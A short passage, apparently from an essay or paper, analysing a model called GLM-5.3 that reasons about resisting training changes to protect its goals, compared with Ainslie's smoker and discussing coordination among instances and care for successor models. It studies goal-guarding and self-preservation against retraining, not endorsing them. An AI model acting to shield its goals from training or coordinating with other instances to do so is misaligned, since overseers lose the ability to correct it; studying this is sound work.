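GLM-5.3's reasoning resembles that of Ainslie's smoker, who refuses a cigarette today because of what it means for later days. The smoker's choice today may only be evidence about her later choices, whereas training changes how later models behave. But one training episode usually changes a model very little, so an instance that wanted to protect its goals would depend on many others doing the same. That gives instances a reason to ask what "we" should do, though Højmark and Newman's account does not show that GLM-5.3 asks this. A model can also care how its successors turn out without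 regarding them as itself, as parents do with their children.
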